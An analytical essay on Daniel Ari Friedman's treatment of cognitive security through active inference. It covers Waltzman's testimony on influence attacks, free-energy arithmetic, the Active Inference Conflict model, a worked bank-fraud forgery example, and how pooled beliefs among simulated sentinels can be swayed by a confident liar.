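# Daniel Ari Friedman on cognitive security as an active inference problem

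## What Friedman means by cognitive security, and the active inference it rests on

Cognitive security is the defence of cognition and sensemaking against manipulation and disruption. Sensemaking is how a person or group turns observations into an understanding it can act on. Daniel Ari Friedman, a biologist who co-founded the Active Inference Institute, treats cognitive security as a modelling problem. In his view, understanding a threat to sensemaking or decision-making should start with a model of what the threatened agent perceives, what it expects and how it chooses what to do. Phones, networks and messages enter the model through the agent's use of them. His modelling framework is active inference, which treats perception and action together as ways an agent reduces its uncertainty relative to its own model of the world.

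### From ant colonies to COGSEC

Friedman (2024), in *Resume*, lists a Stanford doctorate, finished in 2019 under the biologist Deborah Gordon, on how colonies of red harvester ants differ in behaviour, physiology and gene expression. For this research, Friedman counted foragers in Arizona and dissected ant brains. In a July 2023 podcast interview, No Way Out's *Active Inference = Real OODA*, Friedman said an interest in formal models of perception and action began in those years. Friedman described sensemaking as the inbound side of a system and decision-making as the outbound side, and said the same structure appears in a person, a team or an organisation. In 2021, Friedman published an active inference model of ant colony behaviour with four co-authors, including Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated the framework.

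Friedman moved from ants to human groups in September 2020 with *Active Inference & Behavior Engineering for Teams*, written with Alex Vyatkin, Ivan Metelkin, Alexandra Mikhailova and R.J. Cordes. It proposed active inference as a basis for the shared vocabularies, narratives, documents and tools of remote teams. Friedman recalls feeling, when he finished the paper, that the framework promised far more than its applications had delivered. The co-founders set up an Active Inference Lab to narrow the gap. Aguirre, Boik and colleagues (2023) report in *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem* that the Lab began work in 2021 and became a non-profit Institute in 2022, staffed entirely by volunteers. They list cyber and cognitive security among the Institute's challenge areas. They also show how small the field was in 2022, when the medical database PubMed had 103 entries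 for "active inference" out of about 1.77 million.

Friedman also does security work at the Cognitive Security and Education Forum (COGSEC), where Friedman has been a researcher since 2019 and collaborates most often with Cordes. COGSEC's *ATLAS-23* describes one of its larger projects, a collection of more than 1,000 patterns of practice, risk and vulnerability, modeled on the databases in which software engineers record known security flaws. Friedman has also connected active inference with security in work with Cordes and Scott David of the University of Washington. Their *Active Inference in Modeling Conflict* (David, Cordes and Friedman, 2021) describes conflict as interaction between active inference agents. Friedman's later Cognitive Integrity Framework, which the Active Inference Institute's *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced, concerns AI agents that work together.

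### Waltzman's testimony

In April 2017, Rand Waltzman, then a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, testified to a US Senate committee about the weaponization of information. Friedman singles out this testimony as an inspiration for the collaboration with Cordes. *Senate Hearing 115-426* contains both the spoken remarks and a longer written statement.

Waltzman argued that traditional cybersecurity defends information infrastructure, and that an attacker can do serious damage while leaving the infrastructure intact. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, a flood of empty messages overloads a server until it fails. Waltzman compared this with what he called a cognitive denial of service. In December 2011, opponents of the Russian government were using a Twitter hashtag, the name of a Moscow square, to share instructions for a demonstration. Government supporters began automatically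 posting junk under the same hashtag at ten tweets a second. Twitter kept working, and the flood did not violate its terms of service, but readers could no longer find the instructions.

Other attacks combine technical and psychological methods. In April 2013 a group hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. According to Waltzman, the stock market lost and regained roughly $136 billion over about five minutes. The hijacking was a computer intrusion, but the market fell because the attackers had correctly judged how traders would react.

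Waltzman used cases like these to contrast cognitive security with the social engineering already familiar in computer security. In social engineering, an attacker deceives a few people to get into a machine, while cognitive security deals with the biases of large publics and with attackers whose goal is influence. Waltzman also wanted more measurement, and asked for an independent Center for Cognitive Security that would do research, train people and warn of influence campaigns. The evidence in the testimony is a handful of striking incidents, which establish that attacks of this kind happen but give little indication of how common they are or how many minds they change.

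The tools Waltzman proposed largely mapped the information environment, showing who sends what to whom and which narratives dominate in which community. Friedman and Cordes took up the same concern but modeled the agent that receives the information.

### A definition that does not need an attacker

COGSEC's *What is Cognitive Security?* defines cognitive security as the practices, methodologies and efforts that defend against social engineering, by which it means "intentional and unintentional manipulations of and disruptions to cognition and sensemaking". David and colleagues use the same definition.

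In the cybersecurity industry, "cognitive security" has instead meant AI tools, loosely patterned on human cognition, that detect threats to computer systems. COGSEC acknowledges this usage and considers the two meanings intertwined, since research on how people think feeds into the detection tools. Security writers have lately moved towards using the phrase for the security of minds. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier recommends the work of K. Melton, who says most "cognitive exploits" occur during the fast, automatic interpretation that comes before conscious thought.

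Cognitive security also differs from cognitive warfare. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security studies institute, describes cognitive warfare as an emerging military concept that focuses on hostile tactics and still has no formal doctrine. It describes cognitive security as a broader defensive framework. In Friedman's usage, digital security includes encryption and protection against denial-of-service attacks, and physical security includes locking the front door.

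Friedman applies these categories to a driver distracted by a phone, an example with no attacker. The car may be in perfect order, and the phone need not have been hacked. Friedman told No Way Out that this is a cognitive security threat, because the danger emerges from the way a cognitive system uses its surroundings, which are partly physical and partly digital.

If the definition includes unintentional disruption, it also seems to cover a sleepless night, a badly designed form and a noisy neighbour, and a field that broad may have no subject of its own. Other definitions avoid this problem by including an adversary. Stanford mediaX's *A Wicked Problem About Thinking* refers to protection against "malicious" influence, and GCSP's *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground* refers to "external manipulation". *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital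 Era*, a literature review which finds that the field often lacks clear definitions, uses "undesired malign influence or manipulation". *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the related concept of cognitive warfare, calling it a catchall label that hides the distinct processes through which manipulation works.

Friedman could reply that the cases belong together because the same process is damaged in all of them. A person perceives, forms a belief and acts, and something has corrupted that sequence, whether or not anybody meant it to happen. Work on traffic lends this some support. Researchers at Waymo, the driverless car company, used active inference to model two road users meeting at a simplified intersection. Signals and priority rules made the two more likely to agree on who goes first. But when one of them broke the rules or gave a misleading signal, relying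 on those cues could lead to a collision, whether the misleading was deliberate or accidental.

The reply works for deciding what to protect, but less well for deciding how, because an adversary adapts. Waltzman expected Russian operators to improve their techniques once somebody began to resist them, which a confusing road sign cannot do. COGSEC's definition also refers to social engineering "attempts", and an unintentional attempt is hard to make sense of. A wide definition also expands what a government could claim to be securing, which is a problem if, as GCSP warns, overly protective measures can themselves become sources of insecurity. COGSEC itself prefers well-prepared citizens to top-down control of information. The definition is best read as naming something worth protecting. It does not identify which disruptions deserve attention, which would require some account of how perception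 and decision work when they go well.

### Surprise and free energy

Active inference supplies such an account, or at least the notation for one. Its central object is the generative model, an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it observes. The causes are hidden because the agent can't observe them directly. For example, it can read a thermometer but must infer the room's true temperature. The generative model also contains what the agent expects and prefers to observe, which becomes very important later.

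Friedman explains the basic quantities with that thermometer. Suppose an agent expects 40 degrees and reads 45. The mismatch is 5, in degrees. Surprise is something different, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to the observation:

surprise = −ln p(o)

Here o is the observation, and surprise is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A reading of 40 would be the least surprising, and readings further from 40 would be more surprising by an amount that depends on how confident the agent was. If the agent's expectations form a bell curve around 40 with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a reading of 45 is half a nat more surprising than a reading of 40, and a reading of 100 is 72 nats more surprising. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, a reading of 45 is 12.5 nats more surprising than a reading of 40. Friedman wants the agent in the model because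 the same mismatch can be more or less surprising depending on the agent's expectations.

Surprise is often hard to compute. To find p(o), the agent has to add up the probability of the observation under every possible combination of hidden causes, and thirty causes that can each be present or absent already give over a billion combinations. Active inference therefore borrows a device from statistics and works with variational free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and that an agent can reduce step by step:

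F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

In this formula, s stands for the hidden states, q(s) for the agent's current beliefs about them, and p(s|o) for the beliefs that Bayes' rule would prescribe after the observation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so F cannot fall below surprise. The agent can calculate F without the quantities that were too hard to compute. Since p(s|o) equals p(o,s)/p(o), F can be rearranged as the average, under q(s), of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s). The agent already has both terms, the first in its beliefs and the second in its generative model.

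Suppose the agent thinks it 90 per cent likely that the room is at its usual temperature and 10 per cent likely that it has warmed up. A reading of about 45 has a probability of 0.1 in the usual room and 0.6 in the warm one. The overall probability of the reading is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15, and its surprise is 1.90 nats. If the agent keeps its old beliefs, its free energy is 2.12 nats. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a warm room is now 40 per cent. Adopting that belief lowers the agent's free energy to 1.90 nats, which equals the surprise. Perception can close the gap between free energy and surprise, but it cannot make the reading less surprising. To make later readings less surprising, the agent has to revise its model or change the room.

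### Choosing what to do

To change the room, the agent has to act, which in this framework means choosing among policies, the sequences of actions it could take. Its affordances, the actions open to it in its situation, limit the choice. David and colleagues represent the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information in which the past affects the future only through the present. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates its beliefs, selects a policy and acts. By convention, A stands for the link between hidden states and observations, B for how states change from one step to the next, C for the agent's preferences, D for its prior beliefs and E for its constraints or habits of action.

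The agent ranks policies by their expected free energy, G, and picks the lowest. The word "expected" matters, because F scores beliefs about an observation that has already arrived, while G scores a future that may never come about. (David and colleagues blur this slightly: under expected free energy they list "surprise plus informational divergence", which is the formula for F above.) For a policy π, the usual form for each future step is

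G(π) = −E[KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]] − E[ln p(o|C)]

where E[...], not to be confused with the E for habits, is an average over the observations the policy would probably bring. The first term is epistemic value, which measures how far those observations would shift the agent's beliefs. The second is pragmatic value, which measures how well they would match its preferences. Both carry a minus sign, so more of either makes a policy more attractive. Friedman puts them as two questions about a path: how much will I learn by taking it, and how well will it satisfy my preferences? With nothing left to learn, the agent simply pursues what it prefers. With no preferences at stake, it goes after information.

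The agent in the earlier example now gives a 40 per cent chance to a warm room. It could open a window, or it could first check a second, perfectly reliable thermometer. Checking would remove all its doubt, which gives the check an epistemic value of 0.67 nats. A policy that teaches the agent nothing would beat the check only if its outcomes were, on average, more than about twice as probable under the agent's preferences. Once the agent has checked, a second look has no epistemic value, and opening the window becomes the better choice. Friedman gives an everyday example of acting in order to know, in which a person resting a finger on a surface cannot tell whether it is rough or smooth until they move the finger.

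The distracted driver also fits these terms, though this analysis goes beyond what Friedman says about the case. The driver expects a glance at the phone to show who has written, so the glance has epistemic value. But it also interrupts observation of the road, and the driver's beliefs about the car in front go out of date as that car keeps moving. If the driver's model underestimates how quickly this happens, it scores the glance too favorably.

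In active inference, surprise is relative to an agent's generative model, so an animal whose model includes being fed would find hunger in a dark room very surprising. This is the standard answer to the "dark-room problem", critics' long-standing objection that an agent that minimises surprise should seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friedman makes the same argument about organisations. Keeping surprise within bounds "doesn't mean eradicate novelty", and a company can build into its model the expectation that revenue and product use will grow, which would make standing still surprising. Exploration also has epistemic value, because a better model leads to better choices later. Friedman wants to avert the kind of surprise that goes with poor situational awareness and rising risk.

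The answer is sound as far as it goes, but it stretches the word "surprising". When preferences enter the model as expectations, the word means both what the agent did not foresee and what it did not want. A firm that correctly forecasts its own bankruptcy is surprised only in the second sense. It is worth asking which sense applies whenever the framework is used for security.

Friedman says active inference is "not a normative principle" about what anyone should do. It can describe a failing business or a car going off a cliff as readily as a success. It can also describe a person who believes a consistent set of lies. Every new report agrees with the last, so the person meets very little surprise and, by their own measure, nothing is wrong. Calling them insecure requires a standard from outside the model, such as the facts or what they would have wanted to know.

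## How manipulation works in an active inference model

### Two entities and a shared environment

David and colleagues call their account of conflict the Active Inference Conflict (AIC) model. Its basic unit is the entity, which may be a person, a team, a company or a country. An entity has internal states, such as beliefs and preferences. The environment affects it through its sensory states, and it affects the environment through its action states. Everything else is external. When someone reads a text message, the light reaching their eye is part of their sensory states, their moving thumb is part of their action states, and the phone and the sender are external.

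Friston defines the boundary between an entity and its environment by the influences that do not cross it. In No Way Out's *Karl Friston Decodes the Real OODA Loop*, Friston explains that external states affect sensory states but internal states do not, and that internal states affect action states but external states do not. It follows that an adversary cannot write a belief straight into somebody's head. The adversary has to change something in the environment, wait for the change to reach the target's senses, and rely on the target's own model to draw the conclusion. (A drug or a blow to the head takes a shorter route and fits the scheme badly.)

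Two entities in conflict therefore affect each other only through their shared surroundings, which David and colleagues call the niche. Both act on the niche, which also changes on its own, and both observe the result, so each perceives the effects of the other's actions. Each may also have a model of the other, including a guess about what the other will do next. In these terms, manipulation means acting on the niche to influence what someone else infers from it.

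On No Way Out, Friedman gave camouflage as an example of intervening in another agent's sensemaking. The host, Brian Rivera, had described how fighter crews painted a false canopy on the underside of an aircraft so that an opponent could not tell which way it was heading. The opponent sees the paint accurately but misinterprets it.

The attacker is uncertain too, because the target's internal states are hidden. David and colleagues describe all conflict as generating information for the participants, and violent conflict as a "costly ping". A fraudster's opening message might be a ping that takes little effort. Even if it earns no money, it has epistemic value because the sender learns who answers. A target who stays silent denies the sender that information.

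### The decision process and Boyd's loop

David and colleagues place a partially observable Markov decision process inside each entity. They explain it by comparing it to the observe–orient–decide–act (OODA) loop, which the American military strategist John Boyd devised to describe how pilots make decisions in real time. The loop now appears throughout US military doctrine. Boyd presented it in talks and never published on it directly, and David and colleagues think constant reinterpretation has left it without a consistent definition.

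In their alignment, the entity observes by receiving observations, o, through senses, instruments or other channels. It orients itself by combining these with its prior beliefs, D, about the hidden states, s, using the mapping A, which gives the probability of each observation under each hidden state. To decide, it calculates the expected free energy, G, of each policy from its updated beliefs, its preferences, C, and the constraints on its actions, E. It then acts, which changes the niche and leads to the next observation.

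Friedman regards Boyd's OODA loop and active inference as different descriptions of the same phenomena. He thinks Boyd's loop draws attention to the right phenomena but does not by itself provide a way to simulate them. David and colleagues add that active inference covers long-range planning and an entity's changes to its own surroundings, which the basic loop leaves out.

Other alignments are possible. No Way Out's summary of the Friston interview equates Boyd's "orientation" with the whole generative model, whereas David and colleagues bring in preferences only at the decision stage. Propaganda that changes what people want therefore disrupts orientation on the first reading and decision on the second. Calling it an attack on C avoids this ambiguity, because C denotes preferences on either reading.

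### What an adversary could change

David and colleagues report a list of attacks on Boyd's loop, but they give no such list for the parts of their own decision process. The list comes from a writer named Kohalyk, who matched five "gradients" of warfare to points on the loop. The lowest gradient targets the step from decision to action, higher gradients target earlier points, and the highest disrupts observation. Combining Kohalyk's list with the alignment suggests where an adversary could interfere with the decision process. Most of the table below is inferred from the model's structure, and the last column shows what the paper contributes.

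| Part of the model | Possible attack | Matching defence | What the paper states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (o) | Hide, flood or fake what the target sees | Get the same information through another channel | David and colleagues report observation as a target |
| Trust in sources (part of A) | Imitate a reliable source, or discredit one | Learn how often the source's signals are false | Trust is expected reliability |
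| Prior beliefs (D) | Repeat a claim until it seems likely before any evidence arrives | Compare beliefs with records of how often such things happen | Orientation, which uses D, is a target |
| Preferences (C) | Make an outcome seem more desirable or more shameful | Settle goals in advance and review any change | Preferences enter at the decision stage |
| Available actions (E) | Block an option | Keep options that the adversary cannot block | Governments could come to bar digital interactions |

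The Moscow hashtag flood that Waltzman described was an attack on observations. David and colleagues say more about trust than about the other parts. They note that people can trust a signal instead of one another, as drivers do when they rely on traffic lights rather than getting to know everyone else on the road. They recommend that designers use such signals as long as the signals reliably indicate behaviour. Relying on signals also creates a security problem. Attackers have reason to counterfeit a signal that people trust without checking, and few people will be checking when they do.

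Preferences are the hardest part to fit into the scheme. An outsider can alter them only through what the target observes, so the modeler needs a rule for how observations change preferences. Active inference models often leave the preferences, written C, fixed. Such a model can represent someone being tricked into choosing the wrong means to an end they already had, but not acquiring a new end.

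### A message from the bank

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Friedman. A customer who is already nervous about fraud thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an emergency at the bank. A message then arrives, apparently from the bank, telling the customer to move their money at once. The customer believes that such a message has a probability of 0.9 in an emergency and 0.1 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an emergency is now

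(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

But forgers have been busy, and the probability of such a message when there is no emergency has risen to 0.6. The right answer is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 0.27

The customer has reasoned correctly from a model of the source that is wrong in a single entry of A. Telling them how common forgeries have become would help, but teaching them to reason better would not.

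The customer cannot detect the forgery directly from their free energy, because the update has already reduced it to the surprise of the message, 1.35 nats. That surprise is still a small clue, because it would be only 0.42 nats for somebody who knows about the forgeries. A customer who kept both models of the source in mind would find the message two and a half times as probable if forgery is common as if it is not, and would begin to suspect forgery.

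This requires the customer's model to include the possibility of forgery. Friston, discussing the law of requisite variety, a principle from early cybernetics, says that an agent needs as many degrees of freedom as there are controllable aspects of its world. If the customer's model doesn't include the possibility of an impostor, the customer cannot infer that one is present, however carefully they update their beliefs.

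The customer could also ring the bank. A fully reliable call would remove all the doubt that remains at 69 per cent, so it has an epistemic value of 0.62 nats. A sender who wants the money has to outweigh that, for example by adding that thieves will empty the account within ten minutes, which makes the customer expect worse outcomes from waiting. Once the expected harm from waiting exceeds 0.62 nats, paying immediately has the lower G and the customer does not ring.

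The sender only has to make the results of paying at once seem, on average, about 1.9 times as probable under the customer's preferences as the results of ringing first. The threat about the ten minutes changes what the customer expects to happen while they wait, and it can work without making the emergency itself any more believable. The calculation covers only one step, and a customer who also considered how the answer would improve their next choice would value the call more.

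For a customer who knows about the forgeries, the call has an epistemic value of 0.59 nats at 27 per cent, slightly less than before. Knowing about forgery protects the customer mainly by making an emergency seem unlikely, so moving the money looks like a bad idea.

The change in belief is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and does not need active inference. Decision theory can also value the call, by how much the answer would improve the customer's choice, so a call that could not change the choice is worth nothing. Under expected free energy, that call is still worth 0.62 nats, so a customer who had already decided to pay would still have some reason to make it. An experiment could look for this difference between the two theories.

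### Scripts, reflexes and the missing simulations

In their one short passage on modelling cognitive security, David and colleagues say it is hard to measure and model because internal states are hard to represent and their effects are hard to predict. They identify the scripts and reflexes that people learn for familiar situations as a particular target. They argue that much of the threat from social engineering involves developing and exploiting reflexes, and that defenders can use reflexes too.

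They mention several traditional defences, including simplifying problems, introducing routines and bureaucratic procedures, and accepting a satisfactory solution in place of the best one. The bank example shows why a routine can work. A customer who always hangs up and dials the number printed on their card does not weigh the harm of delay against the value of a call, so making a message urgent does not change what they do. But a customer who always reads out a security code when someone claiming to be from the bank asks for it is also following a routine, and here the lack of deliberation leaves them exposed. A useful model would have to specify which cue triggers which habit, and how easily an outsider could produce the cue.

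David and colleagues propose simulating these methods and recommend three software tools for such work, but they report no simulation of their own. The abstract's claim that the AIC model is "demonstrated to be of use in both monitoring and studying conflict" is based only on a discussion of business, legal and other conflicts in the model's vocabulary.

No later simulation seems to have appeared either. Friedman's *All Works & Publications*, which runs to April 2026, lists no work whose title indicates a simulation of the AIC model or of human cognitive security. The closest is *Active Blockference*, which combines active inference with cadCAD, one of the recommended tools. Waymo's simulated intersection included misleading signals, but it concerned road users and has no direct bearing on how people treat messages.

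The paper's formulas for expected free energy include "energy minus entropy" and "accuracy minus complexity", but these are decompositions of variational free energy, the second with its sign reversed. The error matters little in a qualitative discussion, but anyone who writes the missing simulation will have to correct it. A program that implemented these formulas literally would score the customer's beliefs about the message that had already arrived and would never assign a value to the phone call.

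### Influence or attack

If the bank did send the message and the emergency is real, the customer's belief still rises from 20 to 69 per cent, by the same arithmetic. The customer updates in the same way whether the warning is honest or forged. Friedman accepts that active inference describes behaviour without prescribing it. Discussing neurodiversity on No Way Out, he said that behaviour others call irrational is rational, "the ball rolling downhill, given a different generative model". Applied to fraud, this is a humane way to think about victims, who are often not stupid or careless. But it applies equally well to people who have been persuaded honestly, so distinguishing influence from attack requires a criterion from outside the model.

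*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) models deception between agents that reason about each other's beliefs. It does not use active inference, but it offers criteria for deception. The sender must expect to benefit from leading the victim to a specifically false inference, and the victim must then act against its own best interest and in the sender's favour. Being able to interfere with somebody's decisions is not enough.

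The forged message meets these criteria if the customer pays, and the genuine warning does not. A two-entity AIC model could represent everything the criteria require. The sender's policy shows whether the sender chose the message for the false belief it would cause, the niche contains the truth, and the target's preferences give at least a first measure of the target's interest. However, active inference gives no reason to choose these criteria over others.

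If a customer recognises the forgery and deletes it, the second condition fails, though a security team would certainly want to count the attempt. The criteria also exclude a person who sincerely spreads a false rumour and a phone that distracts a driver, because neither case involves an attempt to cause a false inference. The criteria are therefore much narrower than COGSEC's definition of cognitive security, which includes unintentional disruption.

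The most difficult case is a campaign that changes what people want without lying to them. Its targets may make no false inference. If the campaign succeeds, they act on their new preferences, so whether they have acted against their interest depends on whether the old preferences or the new ones count. Parents, teachers and advertisers also change people's preferences. Active inference gives no reason to favour the earlier preferences (C) over the later ones, and any rule that favoured the earlier ones would be a moral or political judgement about autonomy.

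### A framework that fits any behaviour

Critics also object that active inference is too flexible to be proven wrong. If the customer pays at once, a modeler can conclude that the customer thought delay would be harmful, and if the customer rings the bank, that the customer thought delay would do little harm. The modeler can make either action the best policy by choosing priors and preferences afterwards. *A Living Meta-Analysis Architecture for Active Inference* (2026), which appears on Friedman's publication list, acknowledges that the theory's generality "has invited falsifiability critiques". It proposes to answer them by tracking the evidence for each hypothesis separately. In *Predict this*, Samara (2026) addresses the same problem in predictive processing, the wider family of theories to which active inference belongs, and looks for the minimal commitments that make an explanation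 testable.

Friedman said on No Way Out that the framework's generality frustrates some people, but he sees it as an opportunity to take the framework "the last mile" and apply it to systems that people care about. He also said that a map isn't useful just because it can map anything. This is a fair defence of a modelling language, which, like calculus, isn't expected to be refutable by experiment. But it also means that a successful prediction would support a particular model, with its numbers fixed beforehand, rather than the framework, and David and colleagues do not supply such a model for cognitive security.

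A second bank customer knows exactly how common forgeries are, but weeks of alarming news have raised their prior for an emergency to 0.6. When the message arrives, their belief in an emergency also rises to 69 per cent, and they may well pay as quickly as the first customer. Watching them pay would not reveal which number was wrong, although the remedies differ. A warning about forgery would help the first customer but give the second no new information.

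On a day when no message arrives, the first customer would put the chance of an emergency at 3 per cent and the second at 27 per cent. A researcher could tell the two faults apart by asking people on such days how likely an emergency is, and might find that neither fault describes how people respond to their bank.

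## Protecting the sensemaking of groups

### Whether a group can believe something

A researcher can ask the bank customer about their beliefs, but it is less obvious whom to ask about the beliefs of a bank with thousands of employees. David and colleagues use the same model for both. In their account, an entity can contain smaller entities, each with its own model, and two entities that start to cooperate form a new one. This idea comes easily to Friedman, who has studied ants. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, compares the pheromones around a nest to a memory that belongs to the colony, because the ants both follow the trails and change them.

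Somebody defending a group might want to protect how it combines its members' beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves. Suppose three managers must decide whether to pay an invoice, and the company pays only if the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived. The first manager believes both. The second believes only that the invoice is genuine, and the third only that the goods have arrived. If they vote on whether to pay, they refuse by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both conditions pass by two to one and the company pays. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A fraudster who got the managers to switch from one vote to two would receive the money without changing what any of them believed about the invoice or the goods.

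A sceptic could accept all this and still insist that only the managers believe anything, and that "the company believed the invoice" is shorthand for three opinions and a voting rule. The advice to guard the voting rule would still hold, but some of the mathematics would not, because a company without a generative model of its own has no surprise to measure in nats. Friston and colleagues partly address this with the joint free energy of several agents, which requires no group mind. They note that each member may have settled on the best beliefs it can reach alone while the group as a whole could still do better. But somebody has to specify the members' models before calculating anything, and David and colleagues do not do this for any real organisation.

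### Information a group has and does not use

As US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. David and colleagues are more interested in the combination he left out, the "unknown knowns". For a single agent these look impossible, since it is hard to see how anyone could fail to know what they know. David and colleagues list six ways it can happen:

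- The agent holds the information but cannot get at it when it is needed.
- The agent could get at it, but poor cues give no hint that it is relevant.
- The agent ignores it because it conflicts with an existing belief, policy or model.
- The agent chooses not to access it, for security or efficiency.
- The agent has the raw material but has not deciphered it.
- One part of the agent knows, and internal communication is too poor for the rest to make use of it.

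*Narrative Information Management* (Cordes, Applegate-Swanson and colleagues, 2021) retells, for another purpose, a case that shows several of these at once. Police arrested a man they had mistaken for someone with an outstanding warrant. He ended up in a mental hospital, where staff forced him to take psychiatric drugs. The more he insisted that he was somebody else, the more delusional they judged him to be. After nearly three years, a hospital psychiatrist took his claim seriously and confirmed the mistake with a few web searches and phone calls. The wanted man had been in custody in Alaska at the time of the arrest, and this was public knowledge.

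Communication failed because the Alaskan record had not reached the people who needed it. Curation also failed, since nothing prompted anyone to compare photographs or fingerprints. The staff then took the man's own testimony as further evidence for what they already believed.

Expected free energy helps explain why nobody checked for so long. Suppose the staff put the chance of mistaken identity at 1 per cent. A phone call that settled the matter would have an epistemic value of only 0.056 nats, about an eleventh of the value of the bank customer's call at 69 per cent. An agent that is confidently wrong expects to learn almost nothing by checking. A fixed routine would help, as it did at the bank, such as requiring staff to verify every patient's identity.

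David and colleagues conclude that top-down management of information is no longer sufficient in a turbulent environment. This seems partly right, since managers can only request records they suspect exist. Owners also lose little in principle by sharing information, because, unlike land, they still have it after giving it away. But the hospital case could equally support a central register of prisoners that every hospital had to consult. Cordes and colleagues also describe the arrest of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, after an automated international system matched his fingerprints to the 2004 Madrid bombing. The system required further checks after a match, but investigators did not immediately give them due weight. A central register can also spread errors as efficiently as it spreads corrections. The fourth item on the list is especially awkward for security, because any access restriction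 that keeps out an intruder may also keep a colleague from learning something.

### When more information makes decisions worse

Cordes and colleagues think that giving everybody more information, the obvious remedy when information goes unused, can backfire. They argue that when people cannot simplify their surroundings, they simplify how they make sense of them. Someone who receives contradictory material faster than they can integrate it, and who lacks good tools, training or trusted experts, may withdraw from their role or become anxious. They also become worse at setting priorities and noticing contradictions.

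COGSEC's *NIM-21*, the call for collaborators behind this work, describes three such simplifications. People may filter for threats, which leaves them open to conspiracy theories. They may give everything partial attention and integrate none of it. Or they may filter by group identity, which makes them vulnerable to extremists and personality cults. A manipulator could exploit any of the three, even without having caused the overload.

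Active inference does not predict any of this without additions. The formula for expected free energy has no term for the effort of reading. An ideal agent with unlimited time would expect to do at least as well with an extra report as without it. To represent overload, a modeler has to treat reading as an action that takes time, during which other beliefs go out of date, as they do when the driver glances at the phone.

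Cordes and colleagues use the term Narrative Information Management (NIM) for designing, using and studying systems that help people make sense of events as a story. They use "story" in a fairly technical sense. Knowing that a film is a romance rather than a horror film reduces a viewer's uncertainty about how it will end, and a case file or a diagnosis can do the same for someone at work.

They collect seven features of useful systems from existing research. Such a system helps users find gaps in what they know, keep track of the current situation, get explanations and explore unfamiliar material. It also compresses information, manages cases so that users know what to do next, and combines sources into new reports. They then search five fields for features that this research neglected.

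| Field | The difficulty | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | Investors face a flood of advice, much of it from people with something to sell | Advisers with legal duties, and signals of whom to trust |
| Ancestry research | Amateurs search billions of digitised records and copy one another's errors | Prompts that point to likely records, and a warning about errors that accumulate |
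| Cloud computing security | One mid-sized platform would need 40,000 analysts to examine its daily log entries | Automatic sorting of alerts, and permissions no wider than a task requires |
| Translational neuroscience | An Alzheimer's drug improved memory in mice, but patients declined | Attention to inconsistencies, and better links between laboratory and clinic |
| Genomics | Researchers, doctors, officials and the public use the same data differently | Communication between groups with different training |

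These cases added communication between communities, error handling, management of trust signals, and the treatment of users as part of the system. In his genomics section, Friedman warns that misread genetic data could lead a government to impose a needless regional lockdown or fail to impose a necessary one.

The authors chose the five fields from their own experience, and they do not compare decisions made with and without such a system. The fields are a reasonable checklist for designers, but the authors do not measure how much any item helps. They call compression perhaps the most fundamental aspect of NIM, but it deserves more suspicion than they give it. Whoever writes the summary decides what everyone else will overlook, as happened in the hospital with the summary "delusional".

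### Three sentinels who tell the truth

Friston and colleagues present a working simulation of agents that pool their beliefs, which the conflict paper lacks. Three sentinels sit back to back and watch for a visitor who may be a friend or a predator. Each sees about a third of the horizon. They can tell a friend from a predator only at close range, and they must infer movement from successive positions. Each continually broadcasts to the other two its beliefs about the visitor's location, distance and friendliness, along with its confidence in them.

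In one run, the visitor starts in front of the first sentinel and walks clockwise for eight time steps. The third sentinel cannot see the visitor until the fifth step. Without communication, it cannot locate the visitor precisely until then, but with communication it works out the location by the third step. Communication also makes the first sentinel do slightly worse on the third step, apparently because the others distract it.

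The simulations also show how such a language could arise. A "child" that starts with no vocabulary learns its parent's vocabulary almost completely in 32 episodes. Three agents that all start with no vocabulary largely agree on words for locations after about 128 episodes, although they use the same word for two neighbouring places.

All of this requires the agents to be honest and to have compatible models of a shared world. The sentinels are designed to broadcast what they believe, so the simulation shows what honest communication can achieve, but not how the group would cope with a liar.

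Judging by the arithmetic, this scheme would cope badly with a lying sentinel. Each sentinel adds the others' log-probabilities to its own, which for a choice between two possibilities means multiplying odds. Suppose the visitor is a predator and two sentinels each put the chance of this at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, while the third has no opinion. Together they reach 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. If the third instead announces with 99.9 per cent confidence that the visitor is a friend, the combined odds fall to 81 to 999, and the two honest sentinels now see only a 7.5 per cent chance of a predator. Because the scheme treats confidence as evidence, a liar can outweigh the honest sentinels by claiming to be confident enough.

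A sentinel that told the truth until the day it mattered would be far more dangerous than one that always said "friend" for "foe", because the others could learn the second sentinel's usage as they would any other vocabulary. Each sentinel also hears the other two as one combined voice, so it cannot discount one without discounting both. Although no sentinel hears itself, a neighbour can adopt its opinion and repeat it back, and the sentinel may then count the same evidence twice, as people can with a rumour.

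Agreement among agents doesn't protect a group either. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024), which is on Friedman's publication list, describes mutual predictability as a reduction in the group's joint free energy. Agents leave traces that guide others towards the same behaviour, as elephants do when they wear a path through a park. A sect whose members can predict what one another will say also does well by this measure.

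### Educated citizens or controlled information

COGSEC thinks the population should keep the shared channel usable, and wants people to have the education and tools to communicate and collaborate under pressure. It calls this "security through wisdom", and holds that governments will not solve the world's information problems through top-down control.

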